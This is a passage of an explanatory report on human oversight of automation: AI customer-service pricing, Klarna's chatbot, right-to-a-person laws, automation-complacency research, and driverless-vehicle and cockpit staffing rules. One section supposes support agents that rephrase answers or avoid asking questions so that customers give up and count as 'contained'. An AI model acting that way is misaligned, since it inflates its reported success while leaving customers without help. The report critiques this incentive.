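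Counting silence makes some sense, because many satisfied customers also leave without a word. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter arrangement than the current terms, in which Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked. Intercom would then earn nothing from most of the people it helped, and would have to charge more for each confirmed answer to make up the revenue.

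### Who gains when a customer gives up

In this example, where every number except Intercom's price is invented, an operator receives 10,000 contacts. Fin solves 6,000 of them, 1,000 customers give up silently after an unhelpful answer, and 3,000 reach staff, at a cost of $6 each. Intercom bills for 7,000 resolutions at $0.99 each and earns $6,930. The containment rate is 70%, although Fin solved only 60% of the cases.

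If an easier route to a person brings the 1,000 silent customers to staff as well, the vendor loses $990 in fees. The operator saves that $990 but pays $6,000 more in wages, so its net cost rises by $5,010. Neither company gains immediately from helping these customers, and the containment rate falls to 60%, which looks like a decline in performance.

The operator may gain even more from customers' silence if the dispute is about money. If each of the 1,000 customers was owed a $20 refund, the operator keeps $20,000 it owes them. A manager who sees containment rise after a redesign of the chat window may still honestly believe that the agent has improved.

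Competition gives operators a reason to keep human staff. In the example, each silent customer saves the operator about $5. If a customer is worth $100 in future profit, human help pays for itself by retaining just over one in 20 of those who would otherwise leave. For a bank whose customers are worth $1,000 each, one in 200 is enough. A water company has little such incentive because its customers cannot leave.

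The contract can also reduce the conflict. Intercom already does not charge for handovers that the customer requests, but it does charge for those the operator has planned. Its explanation of the change from "resolutions" to "outcomes" says that operators can include a person where compliance requires one. Intercom therefore loses no revenue when, for instance, Fin collects the documents for an insurance claim and passes the claim to staff.

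Charging only for confirmed resolutions would end payment for silent failures, but also for silent successes. If two in five of the 6,000 helped customers confirmed, the vendor would need to charge $2.89 instead of $0.99 to earn the same amount. It might be better to audit a random sample of silent cases, by asking those customers or checking whether they contacted the company again by any route, and pay only for the share that were solved. In the example, the vendor would earn about $5,940, and making it easier to reach a person would no longer reduce its income.

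Intercom lets operators look up every conversation it billed. This helps them find obvious mistakes, but when a customer stops replying, the transcript seldom shows why. Intercom also makes a deduction for returning customers, but its terms mention only a return to the same conversation, so a customer who gives up on the chat and phones the next day does not meet the condition.

### Rephrased answers as retries

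An agent that does not satisfy a customer can ask a clarifying question or rephrase its answer. These are retries too, but each one uses up the customer's time and patience.

A clarifying question is useful when it adds information. An order number may let the agent solve the case, and if it does not, the employee who takes over will already have it. Rewording an answer from the same help article does not help if the article does not cover the problem.

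Suppose the agent in the example makes three more attempts at each of the 3,000 remaining cases before passing it to staff. None of the attempts helps, and a tenth of the customers still in the chat give up after each one. Only 73% of the 3,000 customers then reach a person. The other 813 count as contained, so the containment rate rises from 70% to 78% although the agent has solved no more problems.

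Under its terms, Intercom earns $0.99 if a customer stops replying after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a question. Payment per resolution therefore gives a vendor some reason to build an agent that answers when it should ask. Fin's default settings help prevent delays in reaching a person, since it hands over when a customer asks for one or shows frustration, and Intercom advises operators to add their own escalation rules. Polite customers who neither complain nor ask for a person are most at risk of these delays.

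### Klarna's course from 2024 to 2026

The payments company Klarna is the best-known case of an operator that automated customer service and then hired people again, though the claim about hiring is only partly right.

Klarna froze hiring for all jobs except engineering in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In early 2024 it launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

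These figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month for each of the 700, or one every three minutes of the working day. Even if staff usually handle several chats at once, the assistant was probably taking the short and easy questions. Klarna also claimed, in an announcement it has since deleted, that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. If human staff got the harder cases, equal scores do not show that the assistant did equally well. The scores also leave out customers who gave up without leaving a rating.

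In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He said customers should know "there will be always a human if you want". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was testing a scheme in which people work remotely and, like Uber drivers, log in when they choose. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced staff it still used.

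Many headlines called this a retreat. Klarna told Finextra (*Klarna rethinks AI customer service push*) that it was "evolving" its strategy, and Siemiatkowski said soon afterwards that AI was getting more of the work. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the assistant still handled about 1.3 million errands a month. It had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, but one errand may take several conversations, so the two numbers do not establish a decline.

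By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. Siemiatkowski now wants the assistant to answer easy questions and human help to be a "VIP experience", with staff recruited from among Klarna's customers. According to Smart Cities Dive's sister site on customer experience, he still plans to cut headcount and outsourcing in the long term. CX Foundation reported in February 2026 that he said nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant, because the company had reduced outsourcing and not replaced people who left. Other firms employ the outsourced workers, so his statement could be true even if many of them lost their jobs.

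Klarna therefore let customers reach a person again while keeping its automation. This is decent evidence that a loss of quality can push an operator to keep human help available. It does not show how many customers the earlier arrangement failed, because Klarna publishes figures on conversations and staff, not on solved problems. A reliable comparison would require giving randomly chosen customers an easy way to reach a person, then tracking both them and the other customers, including those who stopped replying.

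### The right to reach a person

Some lawmakers require companies to let customers reach a person. Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2025), has the strictest time limit of the rules described here. Companies may not use automated answering as their only form of customer service, and a customer using a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any moment. Companies must meet 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average", so an individual customer may still wait longer. They also may not cut anyone off because the wait is too long.

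The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, which is sensible where customers have little choice of supplier. Telecoms and finance mainly follow their own sectors' rules. Other sellers are covered if they have at least 250 workers or exceed set limits on turnover or assets. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

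Most of these companies must also pay for a yearly outside audit, which checks whether their service measurements are within 5% of the true values. The audit makes it harder to misreport waiting times. But the three-minute limit applies only to customers who ask for a person, so it does not show how many gave up before asking.

California's right to reach a person starts on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must make a "good faith effort" to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request or offer an appointment within one business day. Appointments let a company spread a rush of requests over quieter hours instead of paying staff to stand by, but they are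 little use to a traveller whose card has just stopped working.

A committee of the California State Assembly described the problem as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in call-centre jobs, sponsored the bill. An early draft required that customers be able to reach a person within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that too rigid, and a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill covered even free services. Legislators extended the limit to 15 minutes and excluded services with a free option.

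Enforcement is the weak part. Only public prosecutors can sue, and a company meets the good-faith standard by using "commercially reasonable" methods designed to comply. The penalty is at most $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The operator in the example saves about $5,000 on its 1,000 silent customers. The text leaves unclear whether each customer kept waiting is a separate violation. If courts decide so, the penalties would far exceed the savings.

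New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that would let customers choose a person over a chatbot. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would also require companies to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that do not answer their question or giving them irrelevant replies. This would limit pointless retries directly, which a right to ask for a person does not. The proposal requires help in a "reasonable and timely manner" but does not specify a number of minutes. In August, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) complained in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that the federal government was leaving some customers trapped while states passed laws.

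Since June 2026, a 2023 European Union directive has given people who buy financial services online the right to ask for a person when the seller uses tools such as chatbots. The European Commission proposed a much broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The ban might cover chat windows that hide how to reach a person. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

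## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

A right to reach a person helps only if that person can still solve the problem. When agents do the routine work, the people who remain see fewer and harder cases. Psychologists have studied such work for more than 70 years, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screening, and have found that people who supervise a reliable machine often miss its failures. This does not mean that every check-in an operator removes makes the remaining ones worse.

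### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation changes the work of factory and power plant staff. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs. On most days the staff just watch, but they have to take over when something goes wrong.

By the time supervisors of an automated plant need to take over, they may have lost the skill to run it by hand. An experienced worker moves a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice, even though an unusual fault requires extra skill. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. The first supervisors of automated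 plants could draw on years of manual work, but their successors never did that work. Bainbridge based this argument on what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and did not measure how much skill supervisors lost.

A person who takes over also needs to know the current situation. Some control-room workers came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote assistant who receives a question from an unfamiliar car in another city has seconds to do the same.

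Bainbridge concluded that machines should handle some failures without human supervision. She argued that a machine should shut itself down if doing so is simple and inexpensive, and that it should respond automatically to failures that develop within seconds, because a person would be too slow. This supports the robotaxi's safe stop and the drone's return to base, at least where the stopping place is safe.

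Graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working despite a fault, can make supervision harder. An automatic control system can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it from the person supervising until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A software agent that quietly retries a failing service has the same weakness. An operator can keep the benefit of graceful degradation if the agent reports its reduced state while it continues working.

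*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that these problems remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

### Watching for a failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

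After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability detected its failures much less often than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. This is automation complacency, in which people check a system less when it usually behaves as expected. It did not appear when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability.

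In a 1996 experiment, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a harder case, in which only one failure occurred per session. People who had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure late in the session than early on. Older vigilance research cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. People with only one task did well in 1993, but their sessions lasted half an hour, so the result does not show that they could keep it up for a whole shift.

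A person can also look carefully and still accept a wrong answer from the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, which also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as beginners. An alarm that brings a person to the screen can reduce complacency, but it doesn't stop the person from then trusting a mistaken recommendation. The reverse of automation bias happened in Austin, where the car had rightly stopped and then accepted bad advice from a person.

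Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning later discussed. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, to compare systems that automated more or less of a task. With more automation, routine performance improved (+0.51), but performance got worse when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also declined somewhat (−0.29).

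The loss seemed largest when a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of those experiments measured that performance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is plausible, because a person who chooses an action has to understand the situation first. Robotaxis and coding agents both choose actions and carry them out.

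These breakdowns are more like a driver suddenly taking over a Level 3 car than a remote assistant answering a question. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces, where the behaviour of the whole system is hard to foresee. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence of a trade-off, but an operator cannot use it to calculate how many errors its own staff will miss.

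### Rare problems among routine cases

Unlike a monitoring task, an approval prompt shows the person each case and requires a decision. The closest experiments are searches for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed targets about four times as often when only 1% of bags contained one as when half did.

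Professionals show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. The images and the expertise were the same, so the difference came from the circumstances, most likely how often cancer appeared.

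People are also more likely to miss the rarer kinds of problem. In a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A developer who has learned to recognise a dangerous deletion may therefore still miss a command that leaks a password if such commands are very rare.

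Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to drifting attention. Other experiments suggest that people give up the search too early, or get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too fast. The last kind of mistake is easy to fix. When one experiment let people correct their previous answer, they caught such errors themselves. A coding agent could likewise wait a few seconds after an approval before running an irreversible command, so that the user can withdraw the approval.

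In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, most approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. This fits the older findings, which suggest that careful people also make this kind of mistake, and that it happens outside software too.

### Which questions disappear

When an operator removes check-ins, human oversight could get better or worse. People who get fewer interruptions may give each remaining question more attention, or they may see so few problems that they miss more of them, take longer to understand each one and gradually lose the skill to solve them.

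Which prediction is right depends partly on whether the operator removes harmless questions or problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent asks 10,000 questions, ten of which concern a dangerous action. A classifier settles 9,900 of them and passes 100 to the user, including eight of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous questions rises from 0.1% to 8%. If the user's catch rates matched those in the baggage game, the user would catch about three of the ten dangerous actions without the classifier and seven with it. The two that the classifier wrongly approved would go ahead unseen.

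Suppose the operator keeps all the questions but improves the agent, so that only one in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action. The agent does less harm overall, but the user is even less likely to catch a dangerous action when one comes up. A third operator drops 99% of the questions at random to save money. Dangerous actions still account for 0.1% of the questions that remain, so the user's attention hardly improves, and the user is no longer asked about 99% of the dangerous actions.

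| Change | Dangerous actions | Questions the user sees | Dangerous share of those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A classifier settles most harmless cases | 10 | 100 | 8% |
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| The operator drops questions at random | 10 | 100 | 0.1% |

People need cases to practise on, so the number of questions each person gets matters as well as the share of those questions that are dangerous. Remote assistants share a pool of cars, so if each car asks half as often and the company halves the number of assistants, each assistant still answers as many questions as before. But a developer whose only coding agent asks once a month gets almost no practice, however well the classifier selects the question.

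How people use the time they save matters just as much. In the 1993 experiment, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks. An assistant who gets fewer questions may therefore check better if the company leaves the saved time free, but worse if it fills that time with other work. The company has a reason to fill it, because it doesn't want to pay for idle time.

Harder questions also take longer to answer. Suppose an average answer takes 30 seconds, including 20 to understand the scene. Without the routine questions, the average might rise to 90 seconds, with 60 to understand the scene and 30 to decide. A fleet that sends a third as many questions would then need just as many assistants as before. If the operator cut staff in proportion to the number of questions, it would have too few assistants, and cars would still wait three times as long for an assistant to work out each answer.

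None of these experiments tested this choice directly. A company could test it by giving some of its remote assistants every question and others only the filtered ones, planting the same errors in both queues, and comparing the results after several months. Half-hour sessions with students cannot show how much skill people lose in a year, or whether a remote assistant who moves from car to car behaves like a pilot who watches one system.

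### Test cases hidden in the queue

One remedy, used in airports for years, is threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the planted pictures make threats appear more often and give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Airports also use them to measure performance, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to retrain.

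Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only one real display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, to 250 real displays raised the share of real targets that the students found.

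A later experiment used two kinds of target and tracked the eye movements of 32 people. The planted cases raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked sooner at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, rather than searching more of the display, and they did not raise more false alarms.

When all the planted targets were of one kind, people found no more of the other kind, which is the method's main weakness. A robotaxi company that plants scenes with school buses would probably get better answers about school buses, but not about a police officer's hand signal. An operator can plant only the errors it has thought of, but it keeps people on duty in large part to catch unfamiliar ones.

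The gain may still justify the cost. In the first section's example, an unchecked action causes an average loss of $5 and a check costs 50 cents. A gain of 7.6 percentage points is then worth 38 cents per action. The experiment used about one planted case for every three real ones, which would cost 17 cents per action. An operator that bears only 40% of the losses gains only 15 cents, so it would not plant the cases. This assumes that the gain would be as large when only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, which Becker and colleagues did not test. Fewer planted cases may be enough, since even targets that made up only a fifth of the planted cases became easier to find.

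Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, likewise analyse feedback in terms of how readily people report a target, which differs from how well they tell targets from harmless items. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. But a second reader doubles the labour, so planting may still be preferable.

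Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the machine. Airport screening avoids much of this loss of trust by telling screeners at once that the threat they found was a test. An operator should also keep test cases out of the queue when real cars are waiting, and make sure that a planted command cannot run even if somebody approves it.

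*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them paid more, though how often a target appeared had a stronger effect. The bonus that Yin and colleagues propose for catching planted errors combines higher pay with more frequent targets.

Many simpler ideas have failed. Becker and colleagues review several, and some of them resemble features that a designer might add to an approval prompt:

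| What researchers tried | What happened to misses of rare targets |
|---|---|
| Showing people which areas they had not yet looked at | No improvement, and no more thorough search |
| Recording people on video | People found more targets overall, but rarity did as much damage as before |
| Showing half of the items at a time | No improvement |
| Making people wait before they could answer | The problem remained |
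| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Asking which item looked most like a target | The effect disappeared, but every picture produced a suspect |

### Rotation, whole plans and manual work

If checking declines after 20 to 30 minutes, people could rotate to another task before then. But newcomers need time to understand the situation. If each person arrives 15 minutes early for a 30-minute turn, the company pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of supervision. Rotation therefore suits short, separate questions better than the supervision of one long process. For example, a remote assistant whose every question comes from a different car has almost nothing to hand over. None of the experiments above measured how many additional errors rotation catches.

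An operator can also ask people to review whole plans instead of single steps. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, which suggests that they read the plans. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also supports this approach, since people coped better with failures when they still helped to choose the action. Bainbridge adds that when a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, nobody can check each one in real time, and people can judge only at a higher level whether they are acceptable.

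Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read and replaces 40 prompts of five seconds each. The user then spends 120 seconds on review instead of 200, but no longer sees commands that depart from the plan. Something else has to compare the agent's actions with what the user approved. How many dangerous actions people catch by reviewing plans is still unknown.

There is better evidence for giving operators practice in manual work. Bainbridge suggested letting staff control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator where that is impractical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in 1996. During the second of three half-hour sessions, they returned an automated monitoring task to participants for ten minutes. Participants detected few of the automation's failures before those ten minutes and significantly more afterwards.

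Ten minutes in 90 is 11% of working time, which is a lot if the benefit fades within the hour. Half an hour of practice in an eight-hour shift would take about 6%. Real manual work may also be slower or riskier than leaving the task to the agent. Remote assistants can practice more safely on recorded scenes, which can include events they have never met. Bainbridge wrote that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because rehearsing known events does not prepare people for every new one.

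The need for practice grows as real cases become rarer. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. If an operator removes most of its check-ins and then cuts training because its staff have little to do, it saves money both times but still relies on those staff for the hardest cases.

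## Laws that require a person to be available

Some lawmakers try to limit how far operators can remove people by requiring that a person be available. These rules range from requiring only that somebody can intervene to requiring a second person in the cockpit.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sifts job applications or assesses credit. Its main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

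- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They require the provider to build intervention points but generally do not require anyone to use them. Under Article 14, for example, an agent that rejects 600 job applications a day need not wait for a recruiter's approval, provided that a recruiter can understand and reverse its decisions. EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, so the employer may have a recruiter approve each rejection anyway. One recruiter working eight hours would then have 48 seconds per rejection.

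Article 14 requires a check-in only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police and border control where the law treats it as disproportionate.

The provider pays mainly for design work, and the employer pays for the recruiter's time. An employer can nominally comply by appointing a recruiter who has an override button but whose quota leaves no time to use it. The article mainly protects the chance to catch errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between the provider and the company that uses the system. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the employer sets the workload. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the 2010 review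 by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates). Vehicles and aircraft have their own approval laws, and coding agents and shop chatbots are not normally high-risk. Europe's best-known duty of human oversight will therefore not directly cover robotaxis, delivery drones or most software agents.

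### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas since July 2021, if each has a technical supervisor. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off or enable driving manoeuvres from outside. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, from a German law firm, adds that the supervisor must be a natural person, so a company cannot give the role to software. The law rules out remote driving, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The ministry chose technical supervision to fit the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty written for vehicles with drivers.

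Suppose a lorry is unloading in a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle stops, and the supervisor looks at the scene before deciding whether to enable the manoeuvre. If the supervisor enables it, the shuttle does the driving. The supervisor can also order the vehicle into its minimal risk condition, under the definition in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, the parliamentary committee's final wording of the bill.

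Requiring a supervisor to enable a vehicle's unusual manoeuvres mainly protects authorisation, because a person decides whether each one may go ahead. The record also shows who decided. But a supervisor who enables every proposed manoeuvre within two seconds meets the requirement only nominally, much like a developer clicking through approval prompts.

The supervisor role costs small operators the most per vehicle. A town that runs five shuttles for 16 hours a day needs one supervisor on duty throughout, which takes about three full-time employees. If one person can safely supervise 50 shuttles, an operator with that many would pay a tenth as much per vehicle for the same three employees.

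The industry objects more to the duties around the role than to the role itself. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues that a compulsory test drive before service is unnecessary because modern vehicles diagnose their own faults. A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition must also be removed from the road without delay, and Bitkom wants this duty read practically, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles. The duty should be read more strictly than that because it limits how long a stopped vehicle stands in a dangerous place. The EU's vehicle approval rules do not set such a limit, and a driverless vehicle has nobody on board to put out a warning triangle or push it aside.

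### California's 30 seconds

California's rules prescribe how fast a person must answer. The state approved them on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 law. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers of driverless cars have had to certify three things since 1 July:

- Staff who know the car's situation answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice link on the car.
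- Staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs.
- The company orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

At a crash in San Francisco, firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up near an overturned vehicle, according to SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The crew could not quickly confirm that the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. Under the new rules, a firefighter who contacted six cars one after another might wait three minutes in total for people to answer, not counting the conversations themselves. A single request to clear the area would cover all six cars. The company would have two minutes to order the cars to leave, but they may take longer to do so.

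This rule helps people correct errors that an ordinary check-in cannot catch, because a firefighter can report a danger that neither the car nor its remote assistant has noticed.

The main expense is idle staff. If 20 crews call within the same half minute, 20 trained people must be free to answer. The company can have them handle requests for help from the cars between these calls, but a blackout increases both kinds of call at once.

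The rules for remote assistants are looser. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires them to be trained and certified for each type of request and to hold a valid driving licence, but it doesn't specify which country must issue the licence. The company must describe how it sets the number of assistants, but the state sets no ratio. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped its plan to issue each assistant an individual permit because the car keeps control of the driving and because permits would burden companies with high turnover among assistants. Remote drivers, who steer the car, still need a permit.

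A company could meet the 30-second limit by answering at once and still take ten minutes to get the car out of the way. The list of powers also contains the word "or", so a literal reading might let a company offer only immobilisation, which would not help an ambulance crew whose way the car is already blocking. SFMTA (2025) objected that the draft rules required no data showing that companies meet the 30-second limit, and the adopted text still relies on the manufacturer's certification. Companies could log answering times automatically, so requiring them to publish the figures would add little expense.

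There is no comparable federal rule. On 31 March 2026, after an inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on where remote assistants work, their qualifications, the delay in their connection to the car, and what companies must report. Markey (2026) also asked NHTSA to investigate, while conceding that remote assistants may be "an important redundancy mechanism". He had not introduced the bill at that point, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

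The reporting duty would probably be the most useful part, because a regulator can't judge whether a company has enough staff without the intervention figures that the companies withheld from Markey.

### China's fixed ratio

A law can set staffing levels directly by requiring a supervision ratio. Human Progress, quoting the industry commentary The AV Market Strategist, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety worker for every three robotaxis. They did so out of concern for traffic safety and fear of job losses among millions of taxi drivers. The requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai reported a ratio of one worker for every 20 robotaxis in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

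The table applies these ratios to the invented blackout example from the section on Waymo, in which 3,000 cars each need a 30-second answer after every ten minutes of driving. The last row uses Waymo's actual ratio in February 2026.

| Cars per person | People on duty | Full-time staff around the clock | Average wait in the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 4,200 | None |
| 20 | 150 | 630 | A few seconds |
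| 30 | 100 | 420 | 4.5 minutes |
| 43 | 70 | 290 | 11 minutes |

A ratio of one to 20 would barely be enough to prevent the standstill. At the old Chinese ratio of one to three, about 860 of the 1,000 people would be idle even at the height of the blackout. That ratio therefore cost a great deal of money and provided very little extra protection against this kind of failure.

A ratio keeps people available to catch errors, and an inspector can check it by counting. But the count does not measure the staff's attention or skill. An operator can meet the ratio with staff who are not trained to answer the cars' questions or who spend the shift on other work. Even conscientious staff are likely to lose concentration if they watch three cars that almost never need help.

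It also weakens the incentive to improve the cars. A company that halves the number of questions its cars send to staff still has to employ the same number of people. Under California's rule, by contrast, a company whose cars seldom block emergency crews gets fewer calls and needs fewer people to answer them.

### Why airliners keep two pilots

Aviation regulators have so far refused to let airlines remove a pilot. Aircraft manufacturers asked the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. The aim was to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, for example from three to two.

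EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this would be as safe as the present arrangement. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines interviews, a large survey of pilots and earlier research with two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and the other used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and system failures. The lone pilot's shift lasted 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and return.

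The researchers found several weaknesses:

- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Slow recovery from sleep.** Earlier research suggests that people can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiment found no effect on performance, but it had few participants.
- **Undetected illness.** In an older study, a fellow pilot noticed a colleague's subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no instrument that could do this as well.
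- **Missing cross-checks.** One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

Loss of cabin pressure would be worse still. At 35,000 feet (10,700 m), people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask.

EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned monitoring systems, so nobody could assess them. The conclusion therefore does not prove that one pilot would be more dangerous. But the companies had to show that removing the second pilot was safe, so the missing evidence kept that pilot in place. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency needs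 more research and new technology before it can recommend going further.

The refusal may cost little for now. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying time, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

The two-pilot rule mainly ensures that a colleague with the same training and the same view of the instruments can catch a pilot's errors. But both pilots can be in the cockpit without both being alert. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or had seen a colleague do so, and European rules already allow a pilot to take a planned nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit. Even then, the napping pilot is within reach, which matters because an airliner cannot stop and wait for help.

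### Who takes the blame

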